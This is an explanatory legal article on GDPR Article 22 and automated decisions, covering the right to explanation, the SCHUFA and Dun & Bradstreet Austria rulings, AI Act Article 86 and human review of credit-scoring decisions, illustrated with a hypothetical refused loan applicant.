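# Computer Law &amp; Security Review on the GDPR, automated decisions and the right to explanation

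## The journal and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions

*Computer Law & Security Review* (CLSR) is a peer-reviewed Elsevier journal on the law of computing, data and the internet. It started in 1985 as *Computer Law & Security Report* and kept that name for more than twenty years, so older citations can seem to refer to a different journal. CLSR was early to cover automated decisions. In 2001 it republished Bygrave (2000), *Minding the machine*, a detailed analysis of the EU's first rule on them that had appeared in an Australian law journal. When the EU was about to replace that rule, CLSR published Veale and Edwards (2018), *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions in the Article 29 Working Party Draft*, on how regulators intended to interpret the new one.

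The new rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it has most of the duties under the law. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as whether she will repay a debt. Each EU country has a data protection authority to enforce the law, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg is the final authority on its meaning. A long preamble of recitals precedes the numbered articles. The recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. Much of the trouble with automated decisions comes from a recital that goes further than its corresponding article.

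The AI Act of 2024 also covers this software. It regulates AI systems by risk, roughly as product law regulates machines. It bans a few practices, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some systems, such as chatbots, and leaves most software alone. The duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, who uses it. Software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but members approved a delay that June, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced. According to a law firm's briefing, NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 GDPR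 remains the main rule on automated decisions.

### Article 22 and one refused loan

Suppose Marta applies for an €8,000 loan on a bank's website. In four seconds, software reads her declared income, payment history and credit agency score, compares the result with a cut-off, and refuses the loan.

Article 22(1) protects people against decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR does not define "decision", but turning down an application is clearly one. This decision was also solely automated, because nobody at the bank opened the file. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or duties, such as the end of a welfare benefit. The refusal had no such effect on Marta, because she had no right to a loan. Her case is still covered, because recital 71 lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as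 an example of a similarly significant effect.

The bank therefore needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2). The first covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The bank will argue that it cannot process thousands of applications by hand. Regulators read "necessary" strictly and reject this argument where a less intrusive method would work. But they have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software for the first sift, so the bank's argument could succeed. The second exception requires an EU or national law that authorises the decision and contains its own safeguards; recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion. The third is explicit consent. Marta would have to agree in express terms and freely, and free agreement is hard to show if the bank offers no other way to apply.

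If the contract or consent exception applies, Article 22(3) requires the bank to provide safeguards, including at least a way for Marta to obtain human intervention, put her side and contest the outcome. Under the second exception, the authorising law itself must provide the safeguards. Marta can then tell a member of staff that the missed payments on her record date from a dispute over a cancelled phone contract. The reviewer must have the power to change the result but is not obliged to approve the loan. The bank must also give her information about the logic involved, a duty that has led to its own series of court cases.

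Article 22(4) restricts all three exceptions when a decision is based on what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Such a decision requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. If the bank's model gives weight to Marta's card payments to a cancer clinic, the bank can no longer rely on the contract exception alone.

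The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for breaches of people's rights. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

### From French law to Article 15

Much of this wording is nearly fifty years old. Bygrave traced the idea to France's data protection act of 1978. Section 2 barred courts from basing any judgment of human conduct on an automated profile, and barred public bodies and companies from basing such a judgment *solely* on a profile. Section 3 entitled people to know and dispute the data and the logic used against them. Spain and Portugal adopted similar clauses in the early 1990s, but hardly any other countries did before the EU put the rule into Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which each member state had to implement in national law.

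The European Commission gave two reasons for Article 15 while drafting it. In 1990 it worried that institutions would base decisions solely on a person's "data shadow", leaving that person no influence over them. In 1992 it added that a computer's output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so officials may give it too much weight and abdicate their responsibility. The second worry is more interesting because it concerns decisions in which a human takes part, which Article 15 did not cover, at least on its face.

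Bygrave counted four conditions for the right in Article 15 and found all of them ambiguous. There had to be a decision, it had to have legal or significant effects, it had to be based solely on automated processing, and the data had to be used to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. He compared the right to a house of cards because it failed if any one condition was not met.

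Three of Bygrave's four doubts carried over to the GDPR. One concerned the word "decision", because he was unsure where advice or a plan ended and a decision began. He thought that a label should not settle it, and that a decision must bind its maker to some degree, so that the maker is likely to act on it. He leaned towards the view that a website makes a decision when it changes its banner adverts to suit a visitor. He also asked whether "significantly" required material harm, or whether the insult of being judged by a machine could be enough. He thought it could in some circumstances, if a fair number of other people would find the reaction reasonable. In reply to commentators who had dismissed advertising as too trivial to count, he said that some of it could matter, plausibly including adverts that offered some people higher prices than others.

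He was firmer about the word "solely". Read literally, it would mean the rule never applied, since a human being wrote the program. He proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated if nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes official, even if a person signs it. Regulators later took much the same view.

Article 22 omits the fourth condition. Bygrave had used it to distinguish two kinds of refusal by a bank. Refusing a cash machine withdrawal because the account is empty involves no assessment of the customer's character, but a refusal based on an analysis of payment history does. Article 22 mentions profiling only as one kind of automated processing it covers, so the empty account must fall outside the rule for another reason, presumably because the effect is too small.

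The GDPR also closed a gap that Bygrave had criticised in the Data Protection Directive. Article 15 of the directive allowed a company to rely on a fully automated decision if it gave the person the contract they had asked for. Bygrave pointed out that an applicant hired solely because of a psychometric test might still find the test demeaning, or might have qualified for a better post. A borrower might also accept a loan without knowing that a fuller assessment of her circumstances would have led to a cheaper offer. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, granting the person's request is no longer enough. The automated decision must be necessary for the contract, and the safeguards apply whether or not the request is granted.

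### A prohibition, or a right to invoke

The most important doubt is an old one about whether Article 22(1)'s "right not to be subject" to these decisions is a right that people have to exercise or a prohibition. If people have to exercise it, Marta's bank may run its software on every applicant and need only deal with the few who object. If it is a prohibition, the bank must qualify for an exception before it uses the software.

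The 1995 Directive let national parliaments choose between prohibiting automated decisions and giving people a right they had to exercise. Norway, as Bygrave recorded, chose the right, and Belgium chose the prohibition. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so the same approach had to apply in all of them.

The case for reading the article as a right that people must invoke starts from the text. The article uses the word "right" and is in the chapter on the rights of data subjects, next to the right to object. The EU adopted a directive on police data on the same day as the GDPR, and the parallel article in that directive requires states to *prohibit* such decisions. This suggests that legislators would have written the GDPR article as a prohibition if they had meant it as one. Luca Tosoni made the fullest version of this argument in 2021, in the journal *International Data Privacy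 Law*.

But the exceptions make little sense if the rule applies only when someone objects, because a bank would then not need explicit consent in advance from people who hadn't objected. The safeguards raise a similar problem. A person who falls under an exception can demand human intervention, which is roughly what a person outside the exceptions would get by objecting, so if the rule were only a right to object, it would hardly matter whether an exception applied. Recital 71 also lists the cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. And most people refused by software don't know that there was an automated decision to object to, although the GDPR requires controllers to tell them.

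The second reading has prevailed. The Article 29 Working Party, the body in which the national data protection authorities then met, called Article 22(1) a general prohibition in its guidance, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed that guidance in 2018. In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice described the rule as a prohibition in principle, which can be breached even if the person affected does not invoke it. The German court had asked a different question, about what counts as a "decision", but the remark is part of the Court's reasoning and a national court would find it hard to ignore. The textual arguments for the other reading were good, and the legislature could still reopen the matter.

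### The regulators' draft of 2017

The Working Party published its guidance as a draft in October 2017. Within weeks Veale and Edwards posted an analysis online, which CLSR then printed. They found that the regulators had gone well beyond clarifying the existing rules, and in places seemed to be extending them or writing new ones. Such guidance does not bind courts. A company that follows it is fairly safe from the regulator, but a judge may take a narrower view.

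The clearest gain was on the meaning of "solely". A controller cannot escape Article 22 by adding a person who routinely applies the computer's output without any real influence on the result. Oversight has to be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The regulators' position is now close to Bygrave's relative reading.

Veale and Edwards counted advertising among the less-explored areas that the regulators had addressed. The Working Party thought that most targeted adverts would not affect anyone significantly, but that some might, depending on how intrusive the profiling was and whether it exploited a known weakness. The final version of its guidelines gives the example of a person in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans. In 1992, by contrast, the Commission thought that sending a brochure to a computer-selected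 list of people adversely affected nobody.

Effects on groups fit less easily into a law built around the individual. The regulators imagined a credit card company that cuts a customer's limit, despite their spotless record, because of the behaviour of other people who live in the same area and shop in the same stores. Article 22 covers that customer, because the decision lowered their own limit. It offers much less to the neighbourhood as a whole, since its rights belong to individuals and each person would have to bring their own case.

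On sensitive data, the Working Party said that a controller can create special category data by inference. On that view, a supermarket that works out a customer's state of health from her food shopping is handling health data, even if it never asked about her health. The Court of Justice took a similar line in a Lithuanian case in 2022 (C-184/20), although the position had looked like a stretch in 2018. The Court held that data from which a person's sexual orientation can be deduced enjoy the special protection. Under Article 22(4), Marta's bank therefore cannot clear itself merely by showing that its application form has no question about illness.

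The guidance was weakest on children. Recital 71 states that decisions of this kind should not concern a child, while Article 22 does not mention children. Veale and Edwards thought that the draft only partly clarified this apparent ban, and perhaps added some confusion. To them, the regulators seemed less willing to settle conflicts between recitals and articles than to explore new ground. The final guidance does not really settle the matter either. It denies that the prohibition is absolute, then recommends that controllers should not, as a rule, rely on the exceptions where children are concerned, and then allows that they sometimes may, for example to protect a child's welfare. A school or a games company would struggle to base a compliance policy on that. The EU has since addressed part of the problem in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which forbids online platforms to show profile-based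 adverts to users they know to be minors.

### SCHUFA and the credit score

Marta's refusal was an easy case because a single company did everything. In lending, a credit agency often calculates the score, the bank receives it, and a member of staff signs the letter. It is then unclear who, if anyone, has taken an automated decision. The agency can say that it only supplied a number and refused nobody, and the bank can say that its employee made the decision. If Marta asks how the score was calculated, the agency denies that the duty to explain automated decisions applies to it, and the bank does not know the formula.

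Case C-634/21 arose from a similar situation. A lender had refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

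The Court held that the score is an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly, to include calculating a probability. The processing was plainly automated profiling. As for the effects, the German court had found that too low a score leads to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges said openly that they wanted to avoid a narrower reading, under which neither of the two companies would have had to answer to the applicant for the automated step.

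Bygrave's test from 2000 would have made this result harder to reach. It required a decision to bind its maker, and a credit agency only sells its score. The Court looked instead at what the recipient does with the score. In effect, it gave legal force to the Commission's 1992 concern that officials might attach too much weight to a machine's output.

The ruling makes an agency's duties depend on its customers' habits, which the agency may not know and cannot control. One bank may refuse everyone below a certain score while another treats the same score as one factor among ten, and the Court did not define "strongly". Agencies also have trouble finding an exception. SCHUFA has no contract with the people it scores, and consent would be awkward to collect and easy to withdraw. The remaining option is a national law, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring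 was compatible with the GDPR.

### The rule under revision

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The general restriction now covers only significant decisions that use special category data, such as health data. For other decisions, a company may rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing, including its own legitimate interests if these outweigh the person's. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A London bank that treats Marta's application the same way therefore needs no exception, as long as its model uses no special category data.

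The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its version of Article 22 drops the "right not to be subject" and allows significant decisions to rest solely on automated processing only in the three existing cases. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. Logically, the complaint looks overstated, since allowing something only in three cases forbids it in all others. The new wording would also rule out the theory that people have to object first. The concern is stronger in court, because judges read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and need not read conditions the same way.

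The proposed change to the contract exception would have a greater effect. It would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it just as well. Marta's bank would no longer have to explain why its staff could not have read her file, which is now the weakest point in its case.

The member states were unenthusiastic about the new structure. Their first joint draft, in February 2026, appears to have dropped it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), rewrites the article but appears to restore the "right not to be subject" at the start of it. Governments could reject the new structure and still accept the separate change to the contract test.

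On 21 October 2026 the EU Council agreed a negotiating position, at its second attempt that month. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that it runs to 179 pages. Public debate about it has mostly concerned cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. Rijo counted more than 1,000 amendments there, and Rudl expects a result in February 2027. Article 22 applies as it stands until the two sides agree on a text.

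## The right to an explanation of an automated decision

Before Marta contests the refusal, she will want to know what caused it. The GDPR addresses this inconsistently in three places. Article 22(3) provides for human intervention and a way to contest the decision, but not for an explanation. Recital 71 adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Articles 13 to 15 require the bank to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with its significance and envisaged consequences for her, but do not use the word "explanation". Articles 13 and 14 cover the notice the bank gives when it obtains her data, and Article 15 covers what it must disclose later if she asks.

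The explicit right to an explanation therefore appears only in the recital, which is not binding. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), which compares the two lists of safeguards, adds that the exact status of recitals is contested and differs between states. The drafting history doesn't help Marta either. In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a version with the right to an explanation in the article itself, but the final negotiations left it only in the recital.

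### The system or the decision

The bank could explain how its system works in general, or why it refused Marta. For the first, it could say that the software combines income, payment history and an agency score, that payment history counts most, and that the bank refuses anyone below the cut-off. It could publish this before Marta applied, and it would be the same for every applicant. For the second, it could tell her, for example, that the missed payments took her below the cut-off. She would learn only from the second explanation that the dispute over her cancelled phone contract is worth raising.

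Lawyers argued about what kind of explanation the GDPR requires, mostly in journals other than CLSR. Goodman and Flaxman's *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) treated the right as part of the new law and concluded that designers would have to make algorithms people can interpret. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to limited information about the system, and that nothing binding entitles them to the reasons for a particular decision.

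Selbst and Powles started instead from the word "meaningful" in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. The information has to mean something to the person who receives it, who is probably not a programmer, and it has to be enough for her to use her other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. A general description of the software is a poor basis for contesting one.

The sceptics had the better argument on the wording of Article 22, but their case was always weaker on Article 15. A notice under Article 13 comes before any decision, so it can only be general. A request under Article 15 can come at any time, including after a refusal. The sceptics could answer that the same phrase appears in Articles 13, 14 and 15 and ought to mean the same thing in each. That is a fair point about drafting, but this reading makes the right of access rather useless to someone in Marta's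 position.

The regulators did not take a side. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, reports that the good-practice annex to the regulators' guidelines suggests that controllers tell people how they built any profile they used and why it is relevant to the decision. Companies could ignore these recommendations at modest risk.

### What national laws added

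Article 22's second exception requires any national law authorising automated decisions to include safeguards, and national parliaments could have made the missing right to an explanation one of them. Gianclaudio Malgieri's *Automated decision-making in the EU Member States*, published in CLSR in 2019, compares what they did. It sorts the countries into four groups, a classification that *The Use of Algorithms within Administrative Procedures* quotes in full.

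Most countries took what Malgieri called a "negative" approach and authorised no automated decisions under this exception. He named nineteen, including Italy, Spain, Poland and Sweden. Germany, and partly Austria and Belgium, took a "neutral" approach, using the exception without adding specific safeguards. The United Kingdom, Ireland and partly Slovenia took a "procedural" approach and prescribed steps such as notifying the person, reviewing the decision or assessing the algorithm's impact. Only France and Hungary were "proactive" and created new rights, such as the right to learn how much weight the algorithm gave to each factor.

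The label "negative" is slightly unfair, since a country that authorises no automated decisions under the exception has nothing to attach safeguards to. Still, about eighteen months after the GDPR took effect, hardly any country had legislated for the kind of explanation mentioned in recital 71.

The French rules are the ones worth reading closely. They apply to individual decisions that a public body makes on the basis of an algorithm, and they require it to:

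- tell the person expressly that it used an algorithm;
- provide, on request, the rules that govern the processing and the main features of how it applied them;
- state how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- identify the data it processed and where they came from;
- give the criteria and the weight they had in the decision.

The administration must give this information in language the person can understand, so a formula is not enough. Administrations with more than 50 staff must also publish online the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council barred administrations from basing a decision solely on an algorithm if they cannot disclose its operating principles without breaching a protected secret. It also barred them from relying solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules, unless the controller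 keeps control of it and validates the result.

These duties go beyond the GDPR by also covering decisions in which software played only a part. Lanna (2026), in *France*, traces the first standards for public algorithms to the data protection act of 1978, in which Bygrave found the origin of Article 22. But the detailed list binds only public administrations, so if Marta lived in France, she could use it against the tax office but not against her bank.

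### What regulators thought companies were providing

Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, tried to find out what happens when people use this right. Their CLSR study covered 30 countries (the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) between December 2020 and July 2021. They wrote a 14-question survey, answered what they could from published material, and sent a blank copy to every national data protection authority, 21 of which replied. To fill gaps, they then interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands.

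The authorities answered one survey question about what controllers generally provide when someone makes an access request about automated decisions, and another about what they themselves considered essential for the information to be meaningful. Between 10 and 12 answered each part of the first question, and about 16 answered the second.

| Type of information | Provided in practice | Considered essential |
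|---|---|---|
| Login to view the data directly | 60% of 10 | 44% |
| Data collected from the person | 100% of 12 | 88% |
| Data obtained from someone else | 64% of 11 | 81% |
| Data inferred about the person | 67% of 12 | 81% |
| Category or profile assigned to the person | 58% of 12 | 88% |
| Description of how the algorithm works | 30% of 10 | 69% |
| Source code | 0% of 10 | 6% |

The row on how the algorithm works matters most here because it is the closest item in the list to "the logic involved". Three out of ten authorities said that controllers provide this information. Oddly, nearly a third of the regulators who answered the second question did not consider it essential, although Article 15 makes it compulsory. Custers and Heijne could not explain this.

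Few authorities objected to leaving out the code, and Custers and Heijne agreed that it could be left out. They compared the code to the chemical formula of a painkiller, which tells a patient much less than a leaflet on the drug's purpose, limits and side effects.

The results on consequences were worse. Only one authority in eight said that controllers list the pros and cons of the processing for the person. Two in nine said that controllers present scenarios, and two in eight that they quantify the significance. Four in eight thought the information was tailored to the individual.

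In their abstract, Custers and Heijne conclude that controllers provide most of this information "rarely or not at all". The paper's figures don't support that, since for five of the seven types in the table, a majority of the authorities who answered said that controllers do provide them. The conclusion fits the description of the workings, the code, and most of the information on consequences, but not inferred data or profiles. The later statement that controllers mostly hand over what people already know is hard to reconcile with the 67% and the 58%.

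The numbers are also too small to support strong conclusions. Eleven of the 21 authorities gave no answer about the workings of algorithms, and their answers could have moved the 30% to anywhere between 14% and 67%. These are also percentages of regulators, who were giving their impressions of what companies do. A regulator mostly hears about an access request when somebody complains, and among the authorities that kept statistics, only Malta and Spain mentioned any complaints about information on automated decisions, with one each. Custers and Heijne acknowledged most of these limits and declined to draw trends from the survey. A study that sent real access requests to a few hundred lenders would be far more convincing.

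Caixabank Payments refused a man a credit card, and he asked the company for his data. He thought the reply was incomplete and complained to Spain's data protection authority. The authority agreed, because the company had not told him the logic behind the decision, or even that an automated system had made it. It ordered the company to answer his request properly.

Ten of the 21 authorities said that companies invoke trade secrets or intellectual property when people complain about access. Four said that they don't, and the rest had no usable information. The survey did not ask how often it happens, but the Bulgarian authority called it rare. The French authority reported that companies sometimes claim a trade secret without showing how disclosure would harm it, and it insists that they give reasons. In Hungary, which is in Malgieri's most demanding group, trade secrets nevertheless had absolute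 protection, so a company could defeat the right of access altogether.

### Getting at the score itself

Marta needs more than the logic. The bank also holds a score and perhaps a label such as "high risk", which she may want to see, correct or have deleted. In *Tell me something new*, published in CLSR, Custers and Vrabec (2024) examined each of the GDPR's rights to see which apply to data that a controller has generated. They distinguished data obtained from the person, data obtained from others, data inferred about her, and the categories or profiles to which a controller assigns her.

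All the rights they examined apply to the first two groups, but only some apply to inferred data and profiles. The right of access covers inferred data at least partly, since recital 63 includes medical diagnoses, which doctors generate, among the data a patient may see. The right to take data to a competitor probably doesn't cover inferred data, because it is limited to data the person has "provided". The right to object and the rule on automated decisions apply to both inferred data and profiles.

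Correction is the hardest case. Marta can prove that a bank has recorded the wrong address, but nothing she does can disprove a recorded 20% chance that she will default, because even repaying every instalment is consistent with that figure. To challenge the calculation, she would need the model and other people's data, which she can't have. Custers and Vrabec therefore answered "no" for the right to rectification. In practice, she can correct the inputs and ask for a new score, which is a remedy if the error is in the inputs.

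Their "no" on deleting profiles is less convincing. They argue that a general model nobody has yet applied to an identifiable person is not personal data. That is right, but a "high risk" label on Marta's file plainly concerns an identifiable person, and they had limited the article to profiles of that kind.

Custers and Vrabec wanted courts to read the rights more broadly, in line with the rights' purpose of giving people control. Their best practical argument was that a company that can extract a score to make a decision can also extract it to answer a request. They accepted that trade secrets could justify withholding some information, but at the time the company itself largely decided how much. They noted that a case from Vienna, then pending before the Court of Justice, might clarify how far the right of access extends.

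### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the Vienna case, a phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract at €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that she was refused even though her credit score was good.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out the facts. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the automated decision. The agency appealed, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. By then it had told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". CK then tried to have the ruling enforced. The City of Vienna refused because it considered that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had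 told her nothing new.

The administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to help determine how much disclosure was enough. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores produced by the same rule during the six months before and after her own. The court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2022.

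The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this question on 27 February 2025. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. This settles the old dispute in favour of explaining the individual decision. The Court relied on Article 15, so the weakness of the recital no longer matters much.

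The Court also suggested that a controller could tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Marta's bank might write that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. This is useful to her and reveals little about the model. But with a complicated model, many such statements are true at once, and the bank chooses which one to send. It could instead tell her that she needed another €300 a month in income, and then she would never think to mention the phone contract.

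Sending her the algorithm alone would not satisfy the duty, because she could not be expected to understand it. She also has no general right to it. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had said so, and Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a law firm's briefing, reads the judgment as affirming that opinion. So not every applicant can demand the formula on the expert's list.

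The Court held that a controller that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or somebody else's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR precludes a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret. Hungary's absolute protection of trade secrets can hardly be reconciled with the same reasoning.

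Critics have called the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who contest decisions, with some reason. CK gets an explanation written by the agency, but the evidence she would need to test it may go only to the regulator. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, had seen the difficulty in the Advocate General's opinion. He wanted explanations to be short and plain, but also sufficient for the person to verify objectively that the method led to the result. It is hard to do both with a complex model. AlgoSoc thought a strict test of verifiability might push lenders towards simpler models, at least for decisions with serious consequences.

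Delay adds to the problem, because few people would pursue a case over a €10 phone plan for as long as CK did. She won in 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what the ruling entitled her to.

The old position was still worse, because a company could claim secrecy, send two vague sentences and wait to see whether the customer sued. Now an authority that can demand the full information, and has a legal duty to keep it confidential, can compare it with the explanation. The customer doesn't need to understand the formula if a competent regulator does. How much this helps will depend on whether regulators have the staff and the will to check, and many of those in the 2021 survey did not know what companies were providing.

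In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining automated decisions to customers. The company's software had rejected their credit card applications despite their good credit ratings, and they had asked for the reasons. The fine is small for a financial company, but it penalises the failure to explain, whereas most earlier cases led only to an order to try again.

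### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right that emerged from *Dun & Bradstreet* applies only if there is an automated decision. If the bank's loan officer really reads Marta's file and treats the score as one factor among several, Article 15 may not entitle Marta to any information about the logic involved. Custers and Heijne argued that Article 15 also covers partly automated decisions, since it refers to "automated decision-making" without the word "solely". The phrase "at least in those cases" leaves some room for that reading. A bank's lawyer would reply that the same sentence refers expressly to Article 22, which is limited to solely automated decisions.

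Article 86 of the AI Act fills much of this gap. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed areas, such as credit, recruitment and access to public benefits. Critical infrastructure is also a listed area, but Article 86 excludes it. The decision need not be fully automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

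The deployer must provide the explanation, so Marta would go to her bank even if an agency calculated the score. Under the GDPR after SCHUFA, she may have to ask the agency instead. The bank must give her clear and meaningful explanations of the role the system played in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. De Cooman, in a commentary on SCHUFA, writes that the explanation concerns the role and use of the AI system in that procedure. Marta could learn that the score weighed heavily in the decision and that her payment history was decisive, but she would still need Article 15 of the GDPR to find out how the agency turned that history into a score.

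Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and other EU or national laws may restrict it. The GDPR therefore mainly covers refusals by software alone, while Article 86 is most useful where a human took a real part in the decision. In some cases it will be unclear which applies, because an applicant cannot know when she writes her first letter whether the bank "draws strongly" on a score.

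Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its starting date is no longer entirely clear. An applicant could argue that it already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the EU has since postponed. She would probably struggle, since the article covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. It would be prudent for a bank to prepare its explanations now, although an applicant would be safer relying on Article 15 until the end of 2027.

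## Human review and impact assessments

An explanation helps Marta only if somebody at the bank can act on it. The GDPR relies on a human reviewer for that, but it also gives human reviewers a different function, which is to keep a decision outside Article 22. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) separate the two functions in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, a working paper whose final version CLSR published in 2023. They thought that legal scholars had focused mostly on transparency and neglected the people who are supposed to check automated decisions.

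### Review before the decision and review on request

In Lazcoz and de Hert's terms, a loan officer who assesses an application before the bank decides is "in the loop", while an employee who looks at it only if the applicant contests the software's refusal is "out of the loop". The European Commission made the same distinction in a 2020 white paper on AI. It wrote that software could refuse a credit card application if a person could review the refusal afterwards, but that only a person should refuse an application for social security benefits.

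If human review happens only on request, Marta has to learn that software refused her, object and argue her case. Lazcoz and de Hert cite Reuben Binns, who objects that such review favours people with the time and resources to complain, and that it corrects only wrongful refusals, because nobody contests a loan they should not have been given. A loan officer who sees every file could catch wrongful approvals too.

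But the officer's involvement also means that Marta loses the safeguards in Article 22(3), and perhaps the information about the logic. The bank therefore benefits considerably from involving an employee, whatever the employee does.

### What makes a review meaningful

The regulators require the reviewer to have authority and competence, which partly closes this loophole. They also expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and, in a review on request, anything the person adds. These conditions are fairly easy to check on paper, but a paper check doesn't show whether the reviewer actually forms a view.

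The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when there are good reasons to doubt it. Working conditions make it worse. Suppose a loan officer handles 90 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves just over five minutes for each. Agreeing with the software takes one click, but if she disagrees, she has to write a justification and may get the blame if the borrower defaults. She could be conscientious and still agree with it nearly every time. A complicated model adds another difficulty because, as Maja Brkan pointed out, a person who cannot analyse the data the machine used will struggle to justify a different result.

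Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether Uber's staff had meaningfully reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber claimed that its staff had investigated the cases. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court adopted the regulators' test of meaningful intervention and accepted that Uber had passed it. In 2023 the Court of Appeal found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. The outcomes seem to have depended on how much evidence each court expected from Uber.

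In a 2022 CLSR article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to justify using faulty software. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that, without continuous testing, oversight could worsen the effects on people. That is plausible under Article 22, because a reviewer who adds nothing can still deprive Marta of her safeguards if no one examines the review closely.

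Lazcoz and de Hert are more hopeful, and cite research in which well-designed cooperation between people and software reduced discrimination and improved decisions. The support for improved decisions looks thin, since the paper they cite for it is about validating medical models on outside data.

### Review as something the controller must prove

Lazcoz and de Hert want to treat human intervention more as a duty of the controller than as a right of the individual. They start from the accountability principle in Article 5(2) GDPR, which makes the controller responsible for lawful, fair and accurate processing and requires it to demonstrate compliance. Human review is one of the measures the controller takes to comply, so the controller must be able to show that the review works. They propose that controllers do this through the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the risk assessment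 that Article 35 requires before high-risk processing.

The legal argument here is strong but limited. Article 35(3)(a) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions. It omits the word "solely", so the bank needs a DPIA even if an officer reads every file. The assessment must describe the measures that protect people's rights, including those in Article 22.

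Testing the reviewers goes further than describing them. The regulators ask controllers to record how far a human takes part and at what stage, but Article 35 does not expressly require statistics on what the reviewers do. A data protection authority could derive such a requirement from the accountability principle, though a bank's lawyer would probably record only the officer's training and authority.

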